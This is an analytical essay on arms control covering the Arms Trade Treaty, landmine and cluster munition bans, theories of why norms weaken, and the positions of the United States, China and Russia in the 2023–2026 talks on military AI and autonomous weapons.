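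Total exports are even weaker evidence of the treaty's effect. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which keeps the standard database on major weapons, American exports grew by 21 percent between 2015–19 and 2020–24, while Russian exports fell by 64 percent and Chinese exports by about 5 percent. The treaty can hardly explain why exports rose in the United States and fell in Russia, since both are outside it. Russia needed its weapons for its own war, and some of its customers had already turned to other suppliers. The treaty also does not require states to export less, so a country could double its arms sales and still comply fully. Halving them would not make it compliant if it sold the remainder to a government that bombs hospitals.

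A proper statistical test would compare each exporter's sales to governments with a record of serious abuses before and after it joined the treaty, then compare that change with the change over the same years among exporters that stayed out. Selection would be a problem here too, since exporters with many abusive customers have more reason to stay out. Weapons often arrive years after the decision to sell them, and records of refused sales are patchy. A few countries also account for most of the trade, so one large contract can skew the result. Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, writing a decade after the treaty gained its first 50 members, thought it was still too early to judge its wider effect and noted that the treaty contains no numerical measures of success. She nonetheless credits it with prompting many countries to adopt or tighten national rules.

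### Members that sell anyway

Britain's record makes it harder to defend the treaty by arguing that its members behave much better than the states outside it. Britain was one of the first governments to campaign for an arms trade treaty, and it ratified in April 2014. A year later Saudi Arabia began bombing Yemen, partly with British aircraft and bombs. Britain went on approving exports while UN investigators and aid groups documented strikes on markets, funerals and hospitals.

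The Campaign Against Arms Trade, a British pressure group, took the government to court. In June 2019 the Court of Appeal ruled that ministers had acted unlawfully, because they had never tried to decide whether earlier Saudi strikes had broken humanitarian law and so could not properly judge the risk of future violations. The government stopped granting new licences for weapons that might be used in Yemen. In July 2020 it announced that it had assessed the earlier strikes, had found only "isolated incidents", and would resume granting licences. The campaigners sued again and lost in 2023.

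The litigation delayed new sales for about a year and forced the government to change how it made the decision, but the government reached the same decision. The judges also relied mainly on Britain's own licensing criteria, which came from European rules older than the treaty and forbade exports where there was a "clear risk" of serious violations.

*Controlling weapons circulation in a postcolonial militarised world*, by Anna Stavrianakis, a British scholar of the arms trade, lists the Yemen exports among the discouraging signs since the treaty took effect. In earlier work, Stavrianakis argued that the treaty mainly legitimises what Western exporters already do. They can cite their membership and assessment procedures as proof that their sales are responsible, and direct attention to illicit dealers and less scrupulous states. Countryman's account of the negotiations supports this reading.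 He described a treaty that would bring other countries part of the way up to the American standard, and he worried that some would treat the risk assessment as "box-checking".

The reply is that a government that claims to follow a standard can be held to it. Impakter's *UN Arms Trade Treaty's Difficult First Decade* notes that the treaty has strengthened legal challenges to arms exports. The clearest success came in the Netherlands, where an appeal court in The Hague ordered the government in February 2024 to stop exporting F-35 fighter parts to Israel. Citing the treaty and European rules, the court found a clear risk of serious violations in Gaza. In October 2025 the Dutch Supreme Court held that weighing the risk was the government's job and told it to reassess the licence. Like the British judges, the Supreme Court constrained the ministers' procedure more than their final decision.

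Stavrianakis is probably right about the large exporters, which had rules in place before the treaty. The treaty seems to have mattered more where countries had few rules of their own. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Prohibitions and Export Assessment* found that members generally put the Article 6 prohibitions into national laws and policies, and that exporting members use similar or nearly identical criteria on violations of humanitarian and human rights law. But the study was deliberately limited to rules and procedures, and did not cover what governments then chose to sell.

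Members have struggled with openness too, though it is a simpler duty than restraint. At their conference in Geneva in August 2026, the European Union, whose members account for about a quarter of the global arms trade, complained that reporting remained low, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes for arms trade transparency, backing global solutions to reporting failures* (2026). It backed an informal forum where governments could explain their difficulties in confidence. The United States, which is not bound by the treaty, has to notify Congress of large arms sales under its own law. Such a notification revealed the Turkish plan to send cluster munitions to Ukraine. Türkiye has signed the Arms Trade Treaty but never ratified it, so it had no duty to report the deal to the members.

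## Why do great powers follow rules they have refused, and what makes them stop?

The United States kept to much of the landmine ban for more than twenty years without joining it, then sent mines to Ukraine. Scholars and officials have offered four main explanations for this kind of behaviour: other states' disapproval, the weapon's military value, the party in power and the needs of allies. Each implies something different about when and how a government will drop its restraint.

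### Disapproval, need, party and allies

The argument from disapproval began with the 1990s campaign against mines. Price (1998), in *Reversing the Gun Sights*, argues that campaigners taught governments what their own security interests were. They did this partly by *grafting*, or attaching the new ban to rules that governments already accepted, such as the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians. They also pressed each government to defend its mines in public, so that the burden of proof fell on whoever wanted to keep the weapon.

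Bower's *Norms Without the Great Powers* offers a theory of how treaties influence states that never join them. The theory assumes that governments care how other governments judge them. When most states join a treaty, the standard of judgment changes, and members apply the new standard to everyone, including states that never signed. An outsider that uses the weapon therefore faces disapproval, and will stop if the disapproval is strong enough. Bower chose landmines as a hard test of the theory, because the largest military powers had rejected the treaty. According to E-International Relations, his later book found that several outsiders had partly adapted to the ban and supported an eventual complete prohibition. Some also promoted other agreements with looser limits.

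Petrova (2019), in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, argues that opposition from great powers can even help a new ban. The United States, Russia and China opposed the landmine and cluster munition treaties, which gave governments that wanted to be seen as leaders a chance to step forward. Campaigners won early support more by praising these governments than by shaming reluctant ones. If Petrova is right, a great power's initial refusal is a poor predictor of whether a rule will spread.

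A sceptic can accept all this and still think that disapproval does governments too little harm to matter in a serious war. On this view, governments give up weapons they do not expect to need, and take them back when a new enemy makes them useful. The states that recently left the mine ban argued along these lines. Defense Magazine's *The Baltics Exit the Ottawa Treaty* summarises their argument that the ban is a strategic disadvantage against an adversary that has more troops and equipment and is not bound by the same rules.

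The military value of mines is disputed. European Leadership Network's *Why states should remain in the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* points out that both sides in Ukraine have breached complex mine belts when they had the engineers, training and coordination. In several cases the mines pinned down the defenders instead. But a government acts on what it believes a weapon is worth, so the effect of disapproval is hard to separate from the effect of need. If Price is right, campaigners changed those beliefs. Once an army stops buying mines and training with them, they become less useful to it, so low demand for a weapon may partly result from the norm.

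The third explanation, which applies mainly to the United States, is that Democratic presidents care more about arms control and the groups that campaign for it, while Republican presidents care more about freedom of action. If this is right, policy should change after the White House passes to the other party, and not at other times.

Allies could restrain the United States because it usually fights in coalitions and keeps weapons on other countries' territory. Allies that belong to a treaty are not allowed to help with the banned weapon, so American commanders who want to use it must plan around those allies or do without their help. Restraint should be strongest where treaty members host American forces or fight beside them. The removal of American cluster munitions from Norway and Britain in 2010 fits this well. ICRC's *Why Nordic governments must uphold the global ban on anti-personnel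 mines* (2026) aims to keep Denmark, Norway and Sweden in the mine ban treaty, now that some of their parliamentarians have taken up the question of whether to stay. It maintains that the ban is fully compatible with modern military cooperation. But the more easily members can cooperate with a country outside the treaty, the less pressure their membership puts on that country.

### The explanations against the dates

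The president's party explains written US policy on landmines fairly well. Obama and Biden limited antipersonnel mines to Korea, and Trump lifted the limit both times. These four changes are weaker evidence than they seem, because each reversal has to go in the opposite direction from the one before. The pattern is weaker for cluster munitions and the Arms Trade Treaty (ATT). A Republican administration made the 2008 promise on cluster munitions, and Biden kept both Trump's directive on those weapons and his withdrawal from the ATT.

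Democratic presidents also needed public pressure. *Undermining Norms*, a 2021 Just Security article that Bower co-wrote, reports that Obama's first landmine review, in 2009, kept the Bush policy. After a public outcry, the administration began a fuller review, which took until 2014. The Biden administration announced its own review only after another outcry.

A president's party explains very little about US transfers of cluster munitions and landmines. Petrova cites a May 2016 *Foreign Policy* report that the Obama White House had blocked a transfer of cluster bombs to Saudi Arabia. In 2023, Biden, who had been Obama's vice president, sent cluster shells to Ukraine. In August 2026 the Trump administration was prepared to let Türkiye send more, so governments of both parties have approved cluster munitions for the same war. Biden made the only known transfers of antipersonnel mines to Ukraine,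 although FCNL's *Understanding Landmines* (2020, since updated) notes that the current Trump policy allows transfer and production as well as use.

Military need predicts the transfers better than changes of government do. Neither transfer followed such a change. Biden sent the shells to meet a shortage and the mines to slow Russian infantry.

Need explains the delay less easily. The United States had millions of both weapons in store when Russia invaded in February 2022, but it took more than sixteen months to announce that it would send the shells and almost thirty-three to approve the antipersonnel mines. In October 2022 the Pentagon announced a shipment of artillery-delivered anti-tank mines, which the treaty allows, two years before the United States approved the banned mines. The ban probably explains some of that gap, but the Russian army's heavier reliance on armoured vehicles early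 in the war and American officials' worries about escalation may also have contributed.

Military need also does not easily explain Trump's decision to loosen the landmine policy in 2020, because no American force is known to have wanted the mines at the time. The Pentagon cited great-power competition, but that was a prediction of future need, which can justify keeping almost any weapon if the prediction is of war.

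Disapproval explains how governments break a rule better than it explains when they break it. A government that expects criticism is likely to keep its plans quiet and describe the breach as exceptional. The first Trump administration finished its landmine review in 2018 but did not announce the result until 2020. Just Security attributes the delay to hesitation about defying international opinion, but the arrival of a new defense secretary in between may be a better explanation. The public learned of the 2025 memo from a newspaper. Biden called the cluster shells temporary and the mines an exception, and supporters of the mine transfer stressed that the mines destroy themselves. All of this is consistent with expecting criticism, but the criticism did not stop the shipments.

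Allies had a good opportunity to restrain the United States over those shipments because some of the shells crossed Germany, but the German government let them through. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American forces fought beside Britain and Australia, both bound by the mine ban, and are not known to have laid antipersonnel mines. This is weak evidence of allied influence, because an army advancing on Baghdad had little use for minefields. In 2026 the United States fought Iran beside Israel, which has not joined the ban, but the mines American forces apparently dropped near Shiraz may all have been of a type the treaty allows.

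The alliance may have mattered more to the smaller countries that left the treaty. Arms Control Association's *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* notes that they decided to leave soon after the United States suggested it might attach conditions to defending NATO members. But Finland's defence minister had said on 18 December 2024 that his country was considering leaving. This was before Trump took office, though after his election, and about a month after Biden approved mines for Ukraine. The American transfer may have made it easier for Finland to defend leaving, though the Finnish government blamed Russia.

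These explanations fit together if we think of a government as using or sending a banned weapon when the military benefit outweighs the combined deterrent of condemnation, trouble with allies and legal obstacles. Need determines the benefit. The norm creates much of the deterrent, and a president's party affects how much weight he gives it. On the strictest version of the argument from need, the deterrent is close to zero. The delay over Ukraine is evidence against that, as is the money spent on substitutes, which comes to over $2 billion since the late 1990s, according to Just Security. But the deterrent cannot be very strong either, since shortages in a war that American troops were not fighting were enough to outweigh it.

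### The three treaties side by side

The treaties differ in how much an outsider gives up by following them and in how easily others can tell when it stops. The table shows the position of the United States.

| | Mine Ban Treaty | Convention on Cluster Munitions | Arms Trade Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military need | Low from 1991 until Ukraine asked for help against infantry | Low after 2003, high in Ukraine from 2023 | Constant, because arms sales support allies and industry every year |
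| Available substitutes | Anti-tank mines, Claymores set off by a soldier, artillery | Fragment warheads and ordinary shells, until shells ran short | Few, because refusing a sale may mean losing the customer |
| Visibility of a breach | High for use, low for storage | High for use, low for transit through allied territory | Low, because a breach depends on what officials knew |
| Pressure from allies and campaigners | Strong, with every other NATO member in the treaty until 2025 | Weaker, because Article 21 lets members join operations with users | Weak, because members also sell to abusive governments |
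| Where the restraint was written down | 1992 statute on exports, presidential policy on use, Pentagon policies of 2020 and 2025 | Pentagon policies of 2008 and 2017, limit on transfers in spending laws | Export statutes older than the treaty, presidential directives |

The statutory ban on exporting antipersonnel mines lasted 32 years under presidents of both parties, while presidents adopted and dropped policy limits on where commanders could use the mines. But laws did not stop Biden from sending cluster munitions and antipersonnel mines to Ukraine. He waived the limit on cluster munitions, and FCNL's *Issue Brief US Policy Landmines* (2021, since updated) argues that the mine transfer violated both the export ban and his own policy. A statute protects a restraint from a new president who dislikes it on principle, but less so from any president who badly wants to send the weapon.

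Great powers may also follow a rule more closely when outsiders can see them break it. The United States has followed both weapons bans most closely on use, and mines and bomblets leave remains that researchers can photograph. It has departed much further from the rules on stockpiles, which few outsiders can inspect. The transfers to Ukraine don't fit this pattern, since the government announced them.

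Substitutes help to explain why some countries accept a ban. Finland and Poland joined the mine ban in 2012, after checking that their forces had workable substitutes for mines. By April 2016 each had destroyed at least a million mines, according to Human Rights Watch's *Leaving the Landmine Ban Treaty Puts Civilians at Risk* (2025). Substitutes do not explain why the two countries later left, since nothing suggests that the substitutes had become worse. Fear of war had grown, and the same substitutes no longer seemed sufficient.

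### How norms weaken

Political scientists disagree about whether a norm in this condition is disappearing. Panke and Petersohn (2012), in *Why Some Norms Disappear?*, argue that norms disappear when violations go unpunished. One state breaks the rule and suffers little for it, so others follow, until nobody treats the behaviour as a violation. Their examples include the old norms against hiring mercenaries and against unrestricted submarine warfare.

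*Norm challenges and norm death* (Panke and Petersohn, 2016) uses six cases to examine why some norms disappear under pressure while others only shrink. A norm is in danger when its challengers are stronger than its defenders. Whether it then disappears or shrinks depends on how precise it is and how stable its surroundings are. Governments can reinterpret a vague norm to allow what they want to do, but a precise norm leaves no room for this and disappears if circumstances change around it.

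The landmine ban is so precise that a government that wants a minefield on its border cannot interpret the text to permit one. It must leave the treaty, break the rule or, like Ukraine, claim to suspend it. The ATT's "overriding risk" standard, by contrast, is loose enough for a government to approve most sales without rejecting the rule. By this reasoning, the treaty that looks stronger is more brittle. It is less clear whether the ban's challengers are stronger than its defenders. Russia and the United States have far more military power than most of the treaty's 162 members, but that doesn't necessarily give them influence over other countries' landmine policies, and neither has tried very hard to change those policies.

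Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013), in *Things We Lost in the Fire*, think that what governments dispute about a norm matters more than how often they violate it. Governments may argue about a norm's *application*, meaning whether it covers a particular situation and what it requires there. Such disputes are normal and can make the norm clearer. Governments may also argue about its *validity*, meaning whether anyone should have to follow it at all. A norm weakens when disputes shift from application to validity and never settle.

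The "responsibility to protect" holds that other states should step in when a government fails to protect its people from atrocities such as genocide. In 2008 the French foreign minister wanted to invoke it in Myanmar, where the military rulers were refusing foreign help after a cyclone. Other governments disagreed, and the dispute made clear that the norm does not normally cover natural disasters. The International Whaling Commission adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982, and by the end of the decade commercial whaling had stopped, partly because the United States threatened to restrict fish imports and fishing rights. But some governments then came to dispute the ban itself, rather than when it applied, and Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling.

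The distinction between disputing a norm's application and disputing its validity works for some of the statements about landmines. Biden's "limited exception" was an argument about application. Hegseth's memo, which defends mines as a way to save soldiers' lives, is closer to a challenge to the ban's validity. Ukraine's suspension is harder to classify because it formally concerns only one war, but its reasoning would excuse almost any state under attack.

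Outsiders are also a problem for this theory. The United States has disputed since 1997 that the ban should apply to it, yet the norm grew stronger for most of that time. A challenge to a rule's validity may do less harm when it comes from a state that never accepted the rule, because members expect such a challenge. When Finland or Lithuania says a total ban no longer suits its defence, it withdraws its earlier agreement. This would help explain why the 2025 exits alarmed campaigners so much.

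*International Norm Disputes* (2023) offers a possible reason why disputes shift to a norm's validity. In its four modern cases, governments turned against the norm itself when they came to see the institutions behind it as unfair. In its two historical cases, privateering and the transatlantic slave trade, the relative power of the challengers mattered more. The landmine exits fit neither pattern well. The departing states complained about Russia, not the treaty's procedures, and they are not especially powerful. China did complain about procedure when the General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by majority vote, yet it later joined.

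*Why norms rarely die* (Percy and Sandholtz, 2022) offers a more reassuring view. It argues that compliance does not measure a norm's strength, because norms can survive long periods of violation and recover. Norms are also parts of larger structures. The mine ban, for example, rests on the older principle that armies must not attack civilians indiscriminately, and that principle would remain if every state left the treaty. Percy and Sandholtz re-examine four norms that other scholars had described as dead or dying, including the ban on torture. They find that the norms had become obsolete, been replaced by other norms or changed in content.

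The landmine norm could plausibly be modified. If more governments adopt the American position, it could come to allow mines that switch themselves off. Percy and Sandholtz could then correctly say that the norm had survived, because they count a norm as dead only when it ceases to exist in any form, which is a very demanding test. But the negotiators at Oslo rejected a rule of this kind in 1997 and would presumably regard its return as a defeat.

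*Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) reviews the field and finds that scholars reach competing conclusions partly because they look at different things: a norm's legal standing, what states do, and how far states agree in what they say. The mine ban is still strong by legal standing but looks weaker by conduct, since two of Europe's largest armies are fighting with mines.

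### Bower's conclusions after 2022

Bower's 2021 article in Just Security, written before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, is specific enough to check against later events. Bower concluded that Trump's 2020 policy had changed little in practice and that the norm was increasingly entrenched among American policymakers and in the armed forces. Bower also expected Biden to return to Obama's policy, and Biden did so a year later. In the same article, Bower admits having wrongly predicted that Trump would leave Obama's policy alone because mines had become so marginal to the American military.

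The article's conclusion about use has held up. No one has confirmed that American forces have used antipersonnel mines since 2002, although the bombs dropped near Shiraz leave some doubt. The article also cited the absence of transfers since 1992 as a sign of the norm's influence, but that record ended in 2024.

The difference between use and transfer may come from the mechanism that Bower and his co-author described. They argued that American forces could not easily return to using mines, because doing so would require significant changes to training, deployment and combat operations. They also expected the stockpile to gradually disappear, because the batteries in the remaining mines cannot be replaced. These obstacles make American use difficult, but they hardly prevent the United States from giving mines to a foreign army that wants them and will do its own training. A norm that works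 by changing an army's habits can therefore restrain that army and still leave its government free to supply others.

Bower and his co-author also wrote that Myanmar was the only country actively using antipersonnel mines, and that the looser American policy had not made the weapon normal elsewhere. By 2026, Landmine Monitor had found new use by the armed forces of five states, and five members had left the treaty. Stohl, in *Undermining a Landmark Landmine Convention*, calls the exits an erosion of a thirty-year norm. American policy may have had little to do with the exits. But Bower's theory is about treaties that succeed without great powers, and the behaviour of one great power now seems to have prompted the largest group of departures from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

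Part of Bower's book supports those who stress interests. He compares the mine ban with the International Criminal Court, which the United States, Russia and China have also refused to join, and finds that the mine ban had the larger effect on outsiders. Among the reasons he considers are that the court intrudes more on sovereignty and depends more on the resources of powerful states. Outsiders conformed more to the rule that asked less of them, as Downs and colleagues would have predicted.

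Bower also asked whether the treaties would have done better with great-power support, and concluded that going ahead without it had not, on balance, done harm. This still seems right for landmines. A treaty with the exceptions the United States wanted might have made the 2024 transfer unlawful, but only if the Senate had ratified it. The Senate never approved the ATT, even though American negotiators had obtained most of what they asked for. The stricter landmine treaty that was adopted led other countries to destroy tens of millions of mines.

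### Too few cases to separate the causes

Most of this evidence comes from the United States. Its policies are usually published or leaked, and Congress, journalists and campaigners argue about them. Russia and China reveal much less, so the United States may look unusually changeable partly because outsiders can see its policies change. The explanation based on party cannot be tested on Russia or China.

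There are also fewer separate tests than the list of dates suggests. Biden made the decisions on both shells and mines during the same war and amid similar shortages, so they are closer to one observation than two. Several causes also changed together. In July 2023, for example, the shell shortage, Russia's own use of cluster munitions and the waiver in American law all favoured a transfer, and the dates alone cannot show which was decisive.

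The record since 1997 contains no clear example of American commanders wanting antipersonnel mines while fighting beside allies bound by the ban, or of a Republican president refusing to send a banned weapon to a partner that badly needed it. Either case would be informative.

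## What have the United States, China and Russia accepted and refused in talks on military AI?

Since 2023, governments have produced two kinds of nonbinding texts on military AI. Each state decides for itself whether to endorse a REAIM summit text or the Political Declaration, an American-led statement on responsible military use of AI and autonomy. The UN General Assembly votes on its resolutions, which no state can veto.

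| Text or vote | States in favour | The three powers |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, February 2023 | More than 50 | United States and China endorsed it; the hosts did not invite Russia |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 49 by January 2024 | United States wrote and endorsed it; China and Russia did not endorse it |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | More than 60 | United States endorsed it; China declined; the hosts did not invite Russia |
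| REAIM Pathways to Action, February 2026 | 45 by July 2026 | None of the three endorsed it |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | 152 | United States for, China abstained, Russia against |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2024 | 166 | United States for, Russia against |
| UN resolution on military AI, December 2024 | 159 | United States for, Russia against |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2025 | 164 | United States and Russia against, China abstained |
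| UN committee vote on autonomous weapons, October 2026 | 163 | Breakdown unconfirmed |

China probably endorsed the first of these texts, the 2023 Call to Action, though press reports disagree. A Reuters report on the 2026 summit, carried by the Indian news site ThePrint, says that around 60 nations, "excluding China", backed the outcome of the first two summits. But *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, says that China endorsed the 2023 text and refused the 2024 one. DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024) agrees. Reuters seems to have confused the two summits, because it credits both with a "blueprint for action", the name of the 2024 text alone.

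Under President Biden, the United States accepted every text in the table that came up during his term. Under President Trump, it has voted against the 2025 resolution and refused the 2026 summit text. The change was limited to political promises, because the Biden administration had also opposed a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. In 2021 it proposed a nonbinding code of conduct instead.

Russia was not invited to the first two summits, so its votes against UN resolutions are better evidence of its views than its absence. China has tended to abstain in votes on autonomous weapons, which lets it avoid both making a commitment and being blamed for opposing one.

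The United States and China have promised each other more on AI and nuclear weapons than they will promise in a larger group. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. A year later, the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons, and RSIS notes that every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained. States can therefore refuse a resolution and still agree on much of the conduct it covers.

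### What the summit texts ask for

The summit texts have become more specific. *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use* (Kahn, 2024) describes the 2023 Call to Action as mainly urging governments to recognise the importance of military AI and of safety and ethics. The 2024 Blueprint said that "appropriate human involvement" must continue in the development and use of military AI. It also discussed risk assessments and the danger that terrorists could use AI to acquire weapons of mass destruction.

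The 2026 text, "Pathways to Action", tries to turn these principles into procedures. It invites governments and companies to build responsible use into a system from planning to retirement. Developers should test a system for defined uses, and operators and their commanders should train on it before using it in operations. Armed forces should keep records detailed enough to reconstruct what a system did, and have a way to report incidents. Software that advises commanders should "support, not replace" human judgement, and people rather than machines remain legally and ethically responsible.

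REAIM suggests that states share national policies and methods of legal review with each other, explore visits to each other's facilities, and consider crisis-communication arrangements in case an AI system causes a dangerous misunderstanding. It also asks governments to anticipate advances that outpace their ability to check a system, "including Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) or even Artificial Superintelligence (ASI)".

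The text does not ban any system, set an error rate or deadline, or create a body that could ask a government what it has done. A commission of experts set up by the REAIM process made five core recommendations in September 2025, but RSIS finds only two of them in the text. The other three were a binding agreement on human control over nuclear use, a permanent dialogue between states, and a central network of experts.

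Many governments would not endorse even this. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process, told Reuters that some were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. In Seoul in 2024, about 60 of the roughly 90 states present endorsed the text, or about two-thirds. In A Coruña, 35 of 85 had endorsed by the close, or 41 percent. RSIS counted 40 endorsers three weeks later, and the list kept by Spain's Foreign Ministry had reached 45 by July. Even if all the late endorsers had attended, 45 would be only a little over half of the states present.

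### Why Washington and Beijing declined

Neither government seems to have published its reasons for refusing the 2026 text. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, described a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each government wants sensible limits but fears accepting them if its rivals do not. That dilemma would apply to most countries with a serious army, including several that endorsed the text.

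The Trump administration's wider AI policy offers a better clue. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the United States declined to sign a general declaration on AI, and Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation. That September, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. The REAIM text does not attempt this, but an administration that distrusts international governance of AI may overlook how modest a particular text is.

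China's foreign ministry published an account of what its delegation said in A Coruña, and Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* includes a translation. The delegation called on states to stop pursuing "absolute military advantage", to support the UN's role, and to ensure that relevant weapon systems "always remain under human control". The wording on human control is firmer than that of the declaration China refused, which asks only for a degree of human involvement that suits the circumstances. But one delegation's statement is easier to reinterpret later than a text that 45 governments have read the same way.

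Geopolitechs also summarises an article by Jin Liang, a reporter for the state-run Beijing Daily. According to Jin, the United States wants to protect its lead in military AI and prefers to write rules with its allies. Jin says China finds "responsible use" too vague and fears that the framework would entrench Western dominance. The article is not an official statement, and its remarks about American motives are what one would expect from a Chinese state newspaper. But Jin also says that China is catching up quickly and needs to preserve room to develop and deploy military AI. Jin had no obvious reason to invent this motive, which is much like the one the article attributes to the United States.

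Jin adds that the United States and China saw little value in signing because the declaration lacked practical binding force. This reason is odd for the United States, which has resisted binding rules in every forum. It makes more sense for China, which has at times said it could accept a legally binding instrument on some autonomous weapons.

### Does the United States still stand by its own declaration?

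The United States presented the Political Declaration at the first REAIM summit, in February 2023. The declaration covers every military use of AI, from payroll to targeting, whereas most earlier talks dealt only with autonomous weapons. According to Kahn, the first version held 12 principles, and a revision that November combined them into 10. The principles include using auditable methods, limiting bias, and giving each system explicit, well-defined functions. The revision added a warning about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

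The revision also dropped a provision on nuclear weapons decisions. By then the United States was seeking endorsers well beyond NATO, and their number rose from 31 in November 2023 to 49 two months later. Kahn called the omission an opportunity for a separate promise among the nuclear powers, since American policy already required human involvement in nuclear decisions and British and French practice implied it.

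Kahn compares the declaration to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, such as the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which reduced the risk that one side would misread the other. The comparison is generous, because the hotline connected the two rivals, whereas neither China nor Russia endorsed the declaration. The declaration also required little change from the United States, since the Pentagon already had a directive on autonomous weapons and a set of ethical principles for AI. As with the Arms Trade Treaty, American diplomats were promoting a standard close to existing US policy.

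The Trump administration does not appear to have renounced the declaration, which is a political promise with no formal procedure for leaving. It also does not appear to have reaffirmed the declaration or tried to recruit new endorsers, so the declaration is probably best described as dormant. The United States refused to endorse the 2026 text in A Coruña, even though much of it repeats what the United States had proposed three years earlier on testing, bias and defined uses. The newer text goes further on sharing information between states, but the overlap suggests that Washington objected less to the content than to making the promise in that setting.

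### How consensus works in the CCW

The talks on a possible treaty take place in the CCW, which has 128 members. Its five protocols each cover particular weapons, and a sixth could cover autonomous weapons.

The CCW is well suited to a state that wants to shape a rule without accepting it. Because decisions require consensus, the state can prevent negotiations from starting or, if they do start, hold out until the others remove the wording it dislikes. It can still decline to join the finished protocol, because each CCW protocol binds only the members that accept it. The United States had only this last option at the 1997 landmine conference in Oslo, where other delegations could outvote it.

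A reluctant state has one reason not to block everything, which is that its opponents may leave and write a treaty elsewhere, as they did with landmines and cluster munitions. Robert in den Bosch is the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group on autonomous weapons from 2024 to 2026. Le Poidevin reported from a March 2026 Reuters interview that he saw a risk that some countries would pursue "a breakaway treaty elsewhere" if the CCW failed to agree.

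CCW members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. In 2019 all of them, including the United States, China and Russia, accepted 11 guiding principles, among them that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. These principles added little to existing law. The expert group's next task was more ambitious but still limited. It was to formulate, "by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (CCW, 2025), which meant drafting parts of an agreement before members had decided whether it would be binding.

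### The text of September 2026

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December draft, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. Unlike the REAIM text, this definition excludes software that proposes targets for a person to approve, however quickly the person does so. A future protocol with the CCW's definition could therefore fail to cover much of the current military use of AI.

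The draft's opening includes the rule that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". Negotiators often use this rule to trade concessions. Here it also meant a state could accept a sentence in one session and reopen it in the next.

The main idea in the draft was "context-appropriate human judgement and control", meaning that the amount of control would depend on the weapon and the setting. A system that shoots down missiles over open sea might need less supervision than a drone looking for vehicles in a town. Varying control in this way is reasonable, but the phrase does not specify how much control is enough, so a government could describe almost any arrangement as appropriate to its context.

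The *CCW Report*, published by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, says that some participants at a January 2026 meeting noticed that the draft no longer contained previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability. These requirements are relatively testable. An inspector can ask whether operators could foresee what a weapon would do, whether investigators could later establish why it did so, and how often it failed. One delegation wanted to prohibit unpredictable systems. Drafting continued until September, so the final text may include some of the missing language.

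The group adopted its report by consensus in early September. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP story, said the text was not yet public. It also quoted Nicole van Rooijen, director of the campaign alliance Stop Killer Robots, accusing the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text. Van Rooijen has campaigned for a strong treaty and is not neutral, but the two governments' public positions make the accusation plausible.

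A state can also weaken a text after accepting it. Türkiye joined the consensus, but a UN transcript records its understanding that the references to control and human judgement, the most important part of the document, "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" (international humanitarian law). Türkiye added that the text should not become a step towards a binding instrument. If the text were ever used as evidence of customary law, lawyers would quote such statements to dispute that use.

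In October 2026, 163 states voted for a new resolution in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The UN General Assembly's resolution from the previous year had called on CCW members to complete their set of elements "with a view to future negotiation". These votes show how isolated the opponents are, but they cannot change the CCW's rules. A state can also vote for a resolution without wanting a treaty soon. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted just over 70 states that had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert text, 66 of them CCW members.

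### A week in Geneva

The CCW holds a review conference every five years, and the seventh ran from 16 to 21 November 2026. It had to decide whether to open formal negotiations on a binding treaty and, if so, how long they should take.

WOZ's *Killerroboter* (2026), by two reporters for a Swiss weekly who were at the conference, describes a proposal that the Swiss official Reto Wollenmann showed a Peruvian colleague on the first evening, at a reception in the UN's Geneva headquarters. Under the proposal, states would prepare the way for negotiations and decide later whether the result would be legally or politically binding. Wollenmann then took the idea to the American and Russian representatives. Five days later the conference agreed on something very close to it.

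The United States reportedly proposed a five-year process leading to a nonbinding text. That timeline would have taken the talks to the next review conference and past the end of Trump's term. The legal news site Jurist likewise reports that the United States favoured voluntary norms over treaty prohibitions. The Trump and Biden administrations differ here mainly in how much effort they have put into nonbinding norms. Biden's diplomats promoted their own nonbinding declaration, while Trump's have refused to endorse the one offered at REAIM.

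Russia objected to both the procedure and the substance of the talks on autonomous weapons. It demanded a rule change to stop observers such as the European Union from speaking. According to WOZ, this demand pushed the talks into informal sessions, closed to the public, from the second day. Russia also argued that humanitarian law already governs these weapons, and cited an earlier paper in which it had said the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests.

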